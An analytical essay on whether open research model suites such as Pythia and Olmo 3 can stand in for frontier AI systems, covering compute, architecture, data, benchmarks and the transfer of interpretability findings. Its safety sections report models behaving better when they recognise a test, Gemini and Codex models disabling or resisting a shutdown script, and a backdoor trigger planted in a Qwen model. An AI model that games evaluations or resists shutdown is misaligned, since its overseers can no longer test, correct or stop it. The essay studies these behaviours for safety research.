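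The small suites are much cheaper to train. Ai2 says pretraining takes about a day on eight B300 processors for the smallest Olmicro model and about a week on 128 for the largest. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* gives Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which is about 180 times the figure for Olmo 3 32B. This cost ratio is lower than the compute ratio, but the two costs were calculated differently, so the difference between the ratios is weak evidence about efficiency.

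### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmicro are all dense models. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the feedforward part of a layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts. A component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs:

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₖ*E*ₖ(*x*)

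where *x* is the token's representation, *E*₁ to *E*ₖ are the chosen experts, and *g*₁ to *g*ₖ are weights set by the router. Marin 535B has 384 such experts in each layer and chooses eight for each token, according to Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*. Two more experts process every token. Developers can therefore add parameters without a proportional increase in the compute needed for each token.

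The largest open-weight models commonly use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and Google's *Systems Engineering Playbook* gives 17 billion of 397 billion for the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. NVIDIA writes that frontier pretraining "has converged on mixture of experts". NVIDIA has an interest in this claim because it sells hardware for training these models, but the open-weight models are consistent with it. Outsiders cannot check the architecture of closed models in the same way.

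If frontier systems are MoE models, the compute figures probably understate how far ahead they are, because an MoE model can achieve more with the same number of operations. Hall reports that Marin's first large MoE model had a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over the project's dense recipe, and 3.6 times in practice on the processors it used. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's later Snowball model outperformed the dense Marin 32B on the tests published with that model, using a tenth of the compute and a sixteenth of the active parameters. Snowball was also trained on different data, so the MoE design may not account for all of the improvement.

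The difference in architecture also affects what researchers can study inside a model. Wojdyla notes that the experts held about 97% of the parameters in a 360-billion-parameter version of Marin that the team considered. To find where such a model stores a fact, researchers have to examine which experts the router selects as well as what each expert does. A dense suite has no router, so it can't show how one develops during training.

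The way engineers spread an MoE model over processors can affect its training. In Marin 535B, different processors hold different experts, and each has room for a fixed number of tokens. When too many tokens need the same expert, the program drops some of them from that expert. Wojdyla reports that 3.4% of all token-to-expert assignments are dropped. A dropped token is still processed by its other experts, but the model's calculation then depends partly on which other tokens were in the batch.

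The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance* describes EMO, a small MoE model from Ai2 and the University of California, Berkeley, with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. In ordinary MoE models, experts tend to respond to superficial features such as prepositions and punctuation. The researchers made all the tokens in a document choose from the same pool of experts, and the experts specialised in subjects such as medicine instead. With only 32 of its 128 experts left, EMO lost about one percentage point on average across several tests. The full model performed as well as an ordinary MoE model with the same training, so how experts specialise can change greatly without affecting the overall score.

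By the usual formula, EMO took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a third of the compute of Pythia 12B. Ai2 now has software for much larger models. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced a new version of Ai2's training framework on 1 October 2026, with a redesigned system for MoE models of up to about a trillion parameters. Wiggers calls it one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. Other groups can use the software to train their own MoE models, but it doesn't give researchers a large Olmo MoE model to study.

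A large open MoE model would also be hard to experiment on. Wojdyla calculates that standard training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, which is almost 8 tebibytes for 535 billion parameters. A B200 processor has 185 gibibytes available, so a researcher would need at least 44 of them just to load the model for further training. By the same calculation, Pythia 12B needs about 179 gibibytes, which would barely fit on one. Fewer researchers can therefore experiment on an open model that is closer to frontier systems in scale.

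### What a single change in architecture does

Ai2's Olmo Hybrid gives some idea of how much one difference in architecture can matter. It is a dense 7-billion-parameter model that closely follows Olmo 3 7B but uses Gated DeltaNet instead of attention in three quarters of its layers, as Qwen3.5 does. Ai2 kept the two Olmo models at similar sizes and training speeds, so the one that needs fewer training tokens also needs less compute.

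According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid*, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens and predicted a sample of web text equally well with 35% fewer. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was noticeably better on a selected set of mathematics and science tests, but slightly worse at coding and general question answering. After mid-training it was ahead in every main category, so a comparison of the two architectures made only at the end of pretraining would have led to a different conclusion about coding.

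The hybrid also handles long texts better. RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. Olmo 3 scored slightly higher at 4,000 tokens, but the hybrid was ahead at 8,000 and its lead grew as the texts got longer. The table shows the scores at 64,000 tokens. YaRN and DRoPE are methods for adapting a model to longer texts than it was originally trained on.

| Model and method | RULER score at 64,000 tokens |
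|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B with YaRN | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with YaRN | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with DRoPE | 85.0 |

The total difference is 14.1 points, but only 6.0 remain when both models use the same method. The other 8.1 come from switching the hybrid to DRoPE.

Ai2 explains the hybrid's advantage by what each type of layer can compute. Attention layers recall exact details well, while recurrent layers are better at tracking something that keeps changing, such as the positions of pieces in a chess game. A model with both can learn tasks that would be difficult with either alone, and Ai2 proved that, under simplified assumptions, this makes training more efficient.

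However, some of Olmo Hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 7B may come from better data, because it trained on the improved mix that Ai2 had made for Olmo 3 32B. Ai2 also fitted scaling curves to compare the architectures under matched conditions. The curves favoured the hybrid, but the differences between their coefficients were not statistically conclusive. They predict that a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens to match a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. If that is right, the hybrid's advantage grows with scale, and comparing small models would underestimate it at the frontier.

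### Long contexts and long reinforcement learning

Like Marin 535B, the newer suites have several training stages and a context of about 65,000 tokens, which brings them closer to current practice than Pythia. But some open-weight models now have much longer contexts. NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* describes one with a context of 1 million tokens, about 15 times Olmo 3's limit.

Context length matters for research on agents, which keep a record of their instructions, reasoning and tool results as they work. NVIDIA says that systems with several agents can generate up to 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that agents can drift from their original goal over long tasks. A researcher could look for this drift in Olmo 3 on tasks that fit within 65,000 tokens. Testing whether it gets worse at 500,000 would require extending the model's context or shortening the record, and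 either change might affect the result.

The amount of reinforcement learning differs even more. Post-training took about 16% of Ai2's time on the first Olmo 3 Think 32B, and reinforcement learning was only part of that. For Grok 4, xAI used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025). Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports xAI's statement that this was ten times what it had used for reinforcement learning on Grok 3.

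These are the company's own claims, and outsiders can't verify them. But if half of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 went into reinforcement learning, that half was about 230 times the compute used for all of Olmo 3 32B's base training. Olmo 3 differs from Grok 4 in the balance between training stages as well as in total compute, so its post-training results are weak evidence of what happens when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining.

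The tasks differ too. Most of Olmo 3's tasks needed only a single response, while NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on tasks that can take many steps, with more than 1.2 million attempts across 21 configurations of simulated environments. NVIDIA has released the model's weights, datasets and recipes, so Nemotron may be a better surrogate than Olmo 3 for some questions about agents. But without intermediate checkpoints, a researcher could not trace how a behaviour developed during training.

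### Public text and private data

Open suites depend largely on text that their developers can collect and republish. EleutherAI built the Pile from existing collections, and Ettinger and colleagues describe the text in Dolma 3 as mainly natural data from crawled sources. Ai2 also published the larger pools from which it selected the training text. These contain 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for mid-training and 640 billion for the long-document stage. In this last pool, 380 billion tokens come from 4.5 million documents of more than 32,000 tokens each.

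More public text is available than Olmo 3 was trained on. Hall writes that Marin's team gathered about 20 trillion tokens of source data for the 535B model, including scientific text, code and records of agents at work. Open developers are therefore limited less by the quantity of data than by the kinds they can use.

Synthetic text, which other models generate, is one of those kinds. The American company Arcee AI trained its open-weight model Trinity Large on more than 8 trillion tokens of it, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, which is more than all of Olmo 3's base training data. Ai2 also uses synthetic text, but mainly in the later stages. A model trained on trillions of tokens of synthetic text may have picked up habits from the models that generated it, and a researcher could not find this out by studying Dolma 3's web pages.

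Companies can also train on data from their own products. According to an unofficial archive of his posts, Musk wrote that "a lot of Cursor data" went into the supplementary training of a new Grok model. Cursor is a program for writing code with AI. It is unclear from this phrase how much data was used, or whether it was records of users' coding sessions, the code they wrote or something else. Records of real users would be difficult for an open suite to match, because publishing them could expose private information and confidential code.

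A publisher may allow a company to train on its archive but not to republish the text, and such a licence would be useless to the developer of a fully open model. The shortage of open data is especially severe in reinforcement learning. Feuer writes that very little high-quality data for it is publicly available, and that other new AI companies buy closed datasets from brokers. Open Athena chose not to because it wanted others to be able to reproduce its work.

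An outsider may know that the developer of a closed system used synthetic, licensed or user data without knowing how much of each, what it contained or what the developer filtered out. This makes the gap in data harder to assess than the gap in compute. An estimate of Grok 4's compute can be wrong by a factor of two without changing the conclusion that it is hundreds of times that of Olmo 3. Outsiders cannot put similar bounds on the contents of a secret dataset. A study might find that a behaviour in Olmo 3 comes from a particular group of web pages, but the same behaviour in a commercial model could have come from the company's user data.

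### Test scores

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is much more capable than one might expect from its compute. The table compares it with the earlier OLMo 2, the fully open K2-V2 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3, using some of Ettinger and colleagues' results. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA tests academic knowledge and reasoning, and PopQA tests factual recall.

| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 Instruct 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
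|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 10.6 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| MMLU | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA | 36.4 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| PopQA | 37.2 | 30.9 | 32.2 | 30.7 |

The two OLMo models have the same number of parameters and took about the same compute to train, but the newer one solves most of the AIME problems, while the older one solves almost none. The newer model scores lower on factual recall. Ai2 changed the data, the architecture and the post-training between the two, so the scores don't show which change was responsible, though training on long reasoning is an obvious candidate for the gain in mathematics. Qwen 3 was trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3.1 and scores higher on GPQA and programming, but lower on AIME.

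Comparisons with frontier systems are more difficult because developers often report different tests. On AIME 2025, which they do share, Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1, Arcee AI's Trinity Large 96.3 and Grok 4 100. The competition has 30 problems, so these scores correspond to about 23, 29 and 30 correct answers. The developers may have used different prompts, tools or numbers of attempts. TBPN Digest takes Grok 4's perfect score as a sign that the problems were in its training data. Researchers can search Olmo 3's training data for the problems, but not Grok 4's.

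AIME is also too easy to measure the gap at the top, because no model can score above 100. On harder tests, the available scores are not quite comparable. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 89.2 on GPQA-Diamond and 89.1 on MMLU-Pro, according to The Decoder. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA, while Ettinger and colleagues label their test simply "GPQA", so the two scores may be for different questions. MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU, so comparing Opus 4.6's score on the first with Olmo 3.1's score on the second would make Olmo 3.1 look almost as good.

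Opus 4.6 is no longer at the frontier either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The record has been rising by about 14 points a year, according to *Trends in AI*. Such an index would be a better basis for comparison than AIME if Olmo 3.1 had scores on enough of the same tests.

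Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Those models are smaller than the leading ones, so Snowball is probably further behind the best closed systems.

### Behaviours that matter for safety

Average scores also miss specific abilities that safety researchers want to understand. In a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues explain that the model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Ai2's short tests of Olmo 3 with search tools can't show whether Olmo 3 could complete a project like this.

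Some frontier systems have also shown signs of recognising when they are in an evaluation. This could make safety tests unreliable, because a model might behave well in the test and differently in use. Recognising a test is not the same as acting on it, however. To look for both in a fully open model, a researcher could write pairs of requests with the same content, one set in an obvious test and the other in an ordinary conversation. She would first check whether the model could tell them apart, then calculate

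effect = (rate of harmful answers in ordinary conversations) − (rate of harmful answers in tests)

A value clearly above zero would mean that the model behaves better when a request looks like a test.

Existing findings about unwanted behaviour in OLMo do not show that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Xiao and Aranguri found that OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests, and Szablewski and colleagues deliberately trained quirks into it, but a model can show either behaviour without knowing that anyone is testing it. Olmo 3 would suit the experiment better than Pythia, which has no post-trained models. If the effect appeared, the researcher could repeat the test after each training stage and search the training data for descriptions of AI evaluations. If it did not, Olmo 3 might be too weak to tell a test from ordinary use, and the result would be little evidence about a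 more capable system.

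## Whether findings transfer, and whether the suites become a new convenience sample

A researcher who finds a mechanism in one Pythia model usually hopes that other models have it too. Trott asks what could justify generalizing from one model to others. Two Pythia 160M models trained with different random seeds have the same architecture and learned from the same collection of text. But a commercial system differs from Pythia 160M in architecture, starting parameters and training data, and outsiders don't know by how much.

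Even when two models differ only in their random seed, researchers have to define what counts as "the same mechanism" in both. Attention heads have no assigned roles before training, so if the fifth head in layer 3 copies names in one model, there is no reason to expect the head in that position to do so in the other.

### Five ways in which two models can match

Neurophysiologists have a similar problem, because no two brains have identical wiring. They compare cells by features such as function, timing and connections. Trott proposes five comparable ways of matching the parts of language models:

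- **Functional:** the components do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Developmental:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Relational:** they work with other components in the same way. An induction head, for example, depends on another head that attends to the previous token.
- **Configurational:** their parameters or activity have a similar geometric structure.

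Only the functional match is essential, but the others can make a claim more precise and convincing. Induction heads are a promising example because they match in all five ways except the configurational one. Trott suggests that mechanisms are more likely to recur if they work directly on sequences of tokens and help predict the next one. Many concepts in safety research, such as deception, start from human behaviour instead, so they may be less likely to correspond to the same mechanism in every model.

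To test the framework, Trott gave Pythia models text from ten English stories and measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token. For a passage of *n* tokens, a head's score is

*R* = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)]

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token *i* to the token before it. A head that attended only to previous tokens would score 1.

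Trott then compared how the highest score in each model changed during training. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and reached higher peaks. Models of different sizes agreed more closely when both were relatively large. The layer where the heads formed was less predictable, even at a single size. In Pythia 14M, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

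These correlations reveal little about later training, because most of the 16 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. Trott also measured where the heads attended but did not test what they contributed to the model's predictions. Trott deliberately chose an easy comparison, between models with similar architectures trained on the same text. If a simple mechanism had failed to recur there, researchers would have had little reason to expect a complicated one to recur in a commercial system.

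Some researchers might reply that they only want to understand individual models. Trott answers that interpretability research generally aims at broader claims, and that it would be much less practical without them because researchers would have to start again with every important new model. Automated tools might make this quick and inexpensive, but someone would still have to run them on each model. Outsiders cannot run them on a closed system, so they would have to rely on findings transferring from other models or on the company's own account.

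### The case for studying small models

Some mechanisms recur across models, which is one reason to expect findings to transfer. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes, and Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters identify indirect objects in much the same way. A broader argument is the "Platonic representation hypothesis" that models learn increasingly similar internal representations as they grow and train on more data, because they are all learning about the same world. Trott found that larger models agree more closely in their development, which is consistent with this hypothesis. But if models converge as they grow, findings from the smallest ones are the least likely to apply to the others.

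Small models also make many controlled trials possible, such as the repeated runs that exposed two failures in *PolyPythias*. A company that trains one frontier model cannot tell how much of the model's behaviour is due to the random seed. Medical researchers similarly use mice because they can control an animal's genes, diet and treatment in ways impossible with patients, even though many drugs that work in mice later fail in people.

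### The case that the important behaviours are missing

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and turned to practical problems in modern models. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

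Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use. They subtracted the difference from the model's activity during testing, which made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a year earlier no model was capable enough for such a study.

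Google DeepMind recommends starting with settings that resemble future systems, such as long reasoning or worrying behaviour in deployed models. It excludes toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and specially constructed model organisms. It argues that these are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. It accepts that good work can be done on them but holds such projects to a higher standard.

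Most of Pythia would fall on the wrong side of this line, since five of its eight sizes have less than 1.5 billion parameters and none of its models has had post-training. Olmo 3 Think fares better because it writes out long reasoning and researchers can compare it with its own base model. In one project that the team supervised, researchers made this kind of comparison and found that a reasoning model differed from its base model mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where it went back to reconsider a step. The base model could also reconsider its work when given the word, but it was poor at judging when to do so.

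Supporters of small models can reply that a missing behaviour can sometimes be added. Google DeepMind itself notes that researchers have used synthetic documents to train evaluation awareness into open models, so they can study it knowing what caused it. It also distinguishes learning about a model from learning about a method. Most facts about a weak model have little direct use for safety, but researchers can still use the model to test whether a tool works. For example, an engineer with a tool for detecting hidden goals can first check whether it finds a goal that someone deliberately gave the model.

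Methods have to transfer too. Szablewski and colleagues found that the success of several tools depended heavily on how they had trained a quirk into the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that tools for monitoring or steering a model can fail when the inputs change. Many of the more detailed methods also require too much compute at frontier scale. Training a cross-layer transcoder, one such tool, on a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours.

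Studying the most capable models does not remove the problem of transfer either, because a finding about one frontier system may not hold for another. Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied once the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority. The safety organisation Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this clarification. Google DeepMind could not find out why because those models were closed. Sonnet 4.5 is also only a surrogate for the future models that concern the team most.

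A commenter on the post objects that the most important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, whose benefits nobody can predict. Google DeepMind agrees that part of the field should work this way but suspects too many researchers already do.

The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular claim than for small models in general. Being able to run many controlled trials helps if the small model already has the mechanism or behaviour in question, but not otherwise.

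### Which models researchers use

The best available count covers science as a whole. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and used automatic classifiers to find 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. The table shows how often the three most common families appeared in the 2026 papers. Papers that use several families can count more than once.

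| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |

Dunivin names seven open-weight families, and neither Pythia nor OLMo is among them. All other open-weight families together appeared in 7.0% of the single-family papers and 31.2% of the rest, so the suites are far from the default in science generally.

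The count also supports the idea that circumstances influence which model researchers choose. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions in 2026 used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of single-family papers with no observed link to China. Cost, language and access could all contribute, and some researchers may have needed a model that was good at Chinese. The share of papers that rely on one family fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in 2026, which is encouraging for anyone worried about convenience bias.

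No comparable count seems to exist for interpretability or safety research. The closest is a pilot study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which compares the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the strength of the methods behind them. It does not count models, and others cannot easily add a count because its list of papers is unpublished.

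The evidence on whether the suites are becoming a convenience sample is indirect. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, chose four models partly for their prominence in the field: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. None is fully open. *MIB* acknowledges that GPT-2 Small, which researchers have studied extensively, may work in a qualitatively different way from larger models trained on more data. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, so a model can remain a default for years after it stops resembling current systems.

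Pythia is probably a default for research on training itself. Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as the options for researchers who need seeds or checkpoints, and only Pythia combines many seeds with several sizes. Trott, Tigges and colleagues, and van der Wal and colleagues all relied on Pythia. So when three studies find that something forms after about 2 billion tokens, they may have found the same fact about the same models three times. Liu and colleagues' comparison of skills across Pythia, OLMo and two models from LLM360 is better evidence for a general pattern.

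Survey researchers have a formula for this kind of overlap. Suppose a study measures *n* models, the results are equally variable, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. If *ρ* were 0.8 within Pythia, its eight sizes would be worth about 1.2 independent models. Two models from each of four unrelated families would be worth about 4.4, with the same correlation inside each family. Nobody knows the true value of *ρ*, which will differ from one question to another, and real families are never completely unrelated. But a finding that holds at all eight Pythia sizes is clearly weaker evidence than eight separate confirmations.

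### A faulty measure at every size

If a measurement doesn't measure what researchers think it does, repeating it on more models won't fix it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that these features correspond to concepts the model has learned. To check thousands of them, they often have another language model write an explanation of each feature and then test how well the explanation predicts where the feature is active.

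Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions that had learned little or nothing. Some of these had random parameters with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of those kept the original embeddings. Another was Pythia's checkpoint from before the first training step. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

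They scored 100 features from each SAE on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. A measure meant to detect learned concepts therefore gave similar results for a network that had learned none. The SAEs also reconstructed the activity of both kinds of model about equally well.

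Comparing trained models of different sizes would not have exposed the problem. Their scores generally rose with size, so a researcher might have concluded that larger models have clearer concepts, but the random models' scores rose too. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models, so someone who had validated the measure on Pythia 70M might have trusted it at larger sizes, where it worked less well.

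Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how many tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represented something more abstract. In the random models, features usually responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that activates on the word *bank* is easy to explain and predict, so it scores well even though it reveals almost nothing about learning. Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks preserve some of the structure already present in language, or perhaps add more.

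Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a high score does not prove that a feature was learned. Their results do not show that SAEs are useless. Earlier research had found that these scores could distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones, and that SAEs extracted more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random model, which takes far less compute than training another suite and works with any model researchers can download.

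A Google DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion about SAEs. It spent the first half of 2024 improving scores for how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed a model's activity, but later felt that it had learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built from SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

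### Replication and narrower claims

The most direct remedy for reliance on one suite is to repeat a study on others. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reruns a study of how GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B handle facts and counterfactual statements, then applies the same experiments to Llama 3.1 8B. The original code was public, but it was spread across several versions, and many scripts needed substantial changes. Llama is a useful addition because another company trained it on different data. But like the other two, it is a dense transformer, so this replication could not show whether the mechanism exists in a mixture-of-experts model.

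Averaging results across several families can hide important differences between them. Suppose an intervention reduces harmful answers by 10 percentage points in OLMo and increases them by 2 in Qwen. The average reduction of 4 points describes neither family. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains that pooling families can make an estimate more precise but less applicable to any one family. Estimating a separate effect for each family avoids this but requires more data from each. The paper also notes that the best choice of training data can change when a developer alters other training settings, so replication with one fixed recipe may miss an important exception.

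Researchers can also state which models a claim covers. For example, they can write "In Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, heads that attend to the previous token form after about 2 billion training tokens" instead of "Language models learn early to attend to the previous token," which readers may apply to any language model. Narrower wording is easy to adopt and would prevent some mistakes, though it provides no new evidence about larger models.

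Testing the finding on a large open-weight model is a better way to get such evidence. A researcher might use Pythia to find out when a mechanism forms, then look for the finished mechanism in a model such as DeepSeek-V3. She couldn't check the timing there, but finding the mechanism would be strong evidence that it survives large changes in size, data and architecture. Not finding it would be harder to interpret, because any of those changes could be responsible. Testing a few models in between, including a larger dense one, would help narrow down which.

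The test can also be technically difficult. Researchers often study a component by replacing its activity with activity from another input. Barez and colleagues explain that in a mixture-of-experts model, the replacement can change which experts later layers use. The researcher then can't easily tell whether the component or the new experts changed the answer. With 256 or more experts in a layer, there are also many more paths to search.

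Recurrent layers, like those in Olmicro, raise their own questions about how models store and update information. Researchers have adapted some tools built for transformers to recurrent models, with varying success.

### Requiring companies to release small versions of their models

None of these remedies gives outsiders access to a company's secret data and training recipe. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian, proposes a law that would partly address this. Any company that released a frontier model would also have to release a small "analog", with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, within one to three months. The company would train the analog on the same data, with the same objectives and a similar architecture, then use distillation from the frontier model in post-training.

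Such a model would be a closer surrogate than Olmo 3 in the respects outsiders find hardest to reproduce. If the frontier model had learned an odd behaviour from its training data, the analog might have learned it too. Meta's distilled Muse Glimmer is somewhat similar, but Meta released it voluntarily, whereas the proposal would make such releases compulsory.

The evidence for transfer comes mainly from steering vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that researchers add or subtract to change its behaviour. In one study, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. They translated this vector for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. In both, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. Another study transferred vectors from Llama models with 1 and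 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked like vectors made for that model.

These results are impressive for experiments that cost less than $80 in computing time. However, the small model always had at least an eighth as many parameters as its target, whereas an analog would have between a twentieth and a two-hundredth. No target had more than 8 billion parameters. Translating a vector also requires access to the larger model's parameters or internal activity, so an outsider who found a useful vector in an analog would need the company's help to apply it. Narmeen Oozeer is an author of both the first study and the proposal, which makes independent confirmation more important.

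Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may exist only in the frontier model and that research on transfer is at an early stage. Google DeepMind raises the same objection to small models in general, and training on identical data would not overcome it. For example, an analog might be too weak to recognise a safety test even if the frontier model routinely does.

The proposal also requires less openness than its purpose suggests. Companies would have to publish the weights, a general description of the data, and training scripts or equivalent documentation, but not the data themselves or any checkpoints. An analog would therefore be an open-weight model, not a fully open one. Distillation would also complicate some results, as it does in other small models.

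Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. Most of this is for 5,700 GPU-hours of training. That seems too low if the analog must train on all the same data. With 18 trillion tokens, as many as Marin 535B, a dense 8-billion-parameter model would take

6 × 8 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations

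This is nearly four fifths of the compute for Olmo 3 32B's base training. It would cost about $1.8 million at the price per GPU-hour that Ai2 used, or about $11 million at the cloud price in the proposal. Even the higher figure is only around 2% of the estimated cost of Grok 4, so cost is a weak objection to the proposal, despite the low estimate.

Companies may have stronger reasons to resist. An analog could reveal something about their data or methods, help people develop attacks on the full model, or take some of its customers. The size limit and the delay before release are meant to reduce these risks, but lowering the size limit makes an analog less useful for research as well as for misuse. Upadhyay and colleagues also concede that the policy could draw attention away from other safety rules. They suggest starting with a year of voluntary or subsidised releases, which would be a good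 time to test transfer. A company could choose several findings from its analog in advance, check them on the frontier model, and publish the failures along with the successes.

### Public money for larger open models

Governments can also pay for larger fully open models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NVIDIA awarded Ai2 $152 million, including $77 million from NVIDIA, for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (NSF OMAI). Ai2 leads the project with four universities. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the project's computing cluster, which uses NVIDIA B300 systems, began operating in May 2026.

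OMAI's total funding is about 55 times what Ai2 estimates it cost to train Olmo 3 32B, but less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. It also has to support much more than one training run, since Ai2 plans work on agents, models that handle images and video as well as text, and larger-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning. Early results include Olmo Hybrid, the video-understanding model Molmo 2, and research on search agents that learn from earlier attempts. OMAI could therefore bring fully open models closer to frontier systems in the tasks they can perform, even if a large gap in compute remains.

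Ai2 argues that openness gets more out of the same money. Its internal research suggests that, in some cases, 82% of a training effort goes into exploration rather than the final model. Companies usually keep those experiments private, but other researchers can learn from Ai2's. The failed and discarded runs may be particularly valuable for studying convenience bias, because they show how a result changes when the training recipe changes.

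Public funding could also increase researchers' dependence on one developer. If the best fully open models all come from Ai2, researchers will use them, and many findings will reflect the peculiarities of Ai2's data and methods. Part of the money could pay for repeated runs with different seeds, or for training the same architecture on another group's data. These runs would not produce a record-breaking model, but they would help researchers find out which of their results depend on Olmo.
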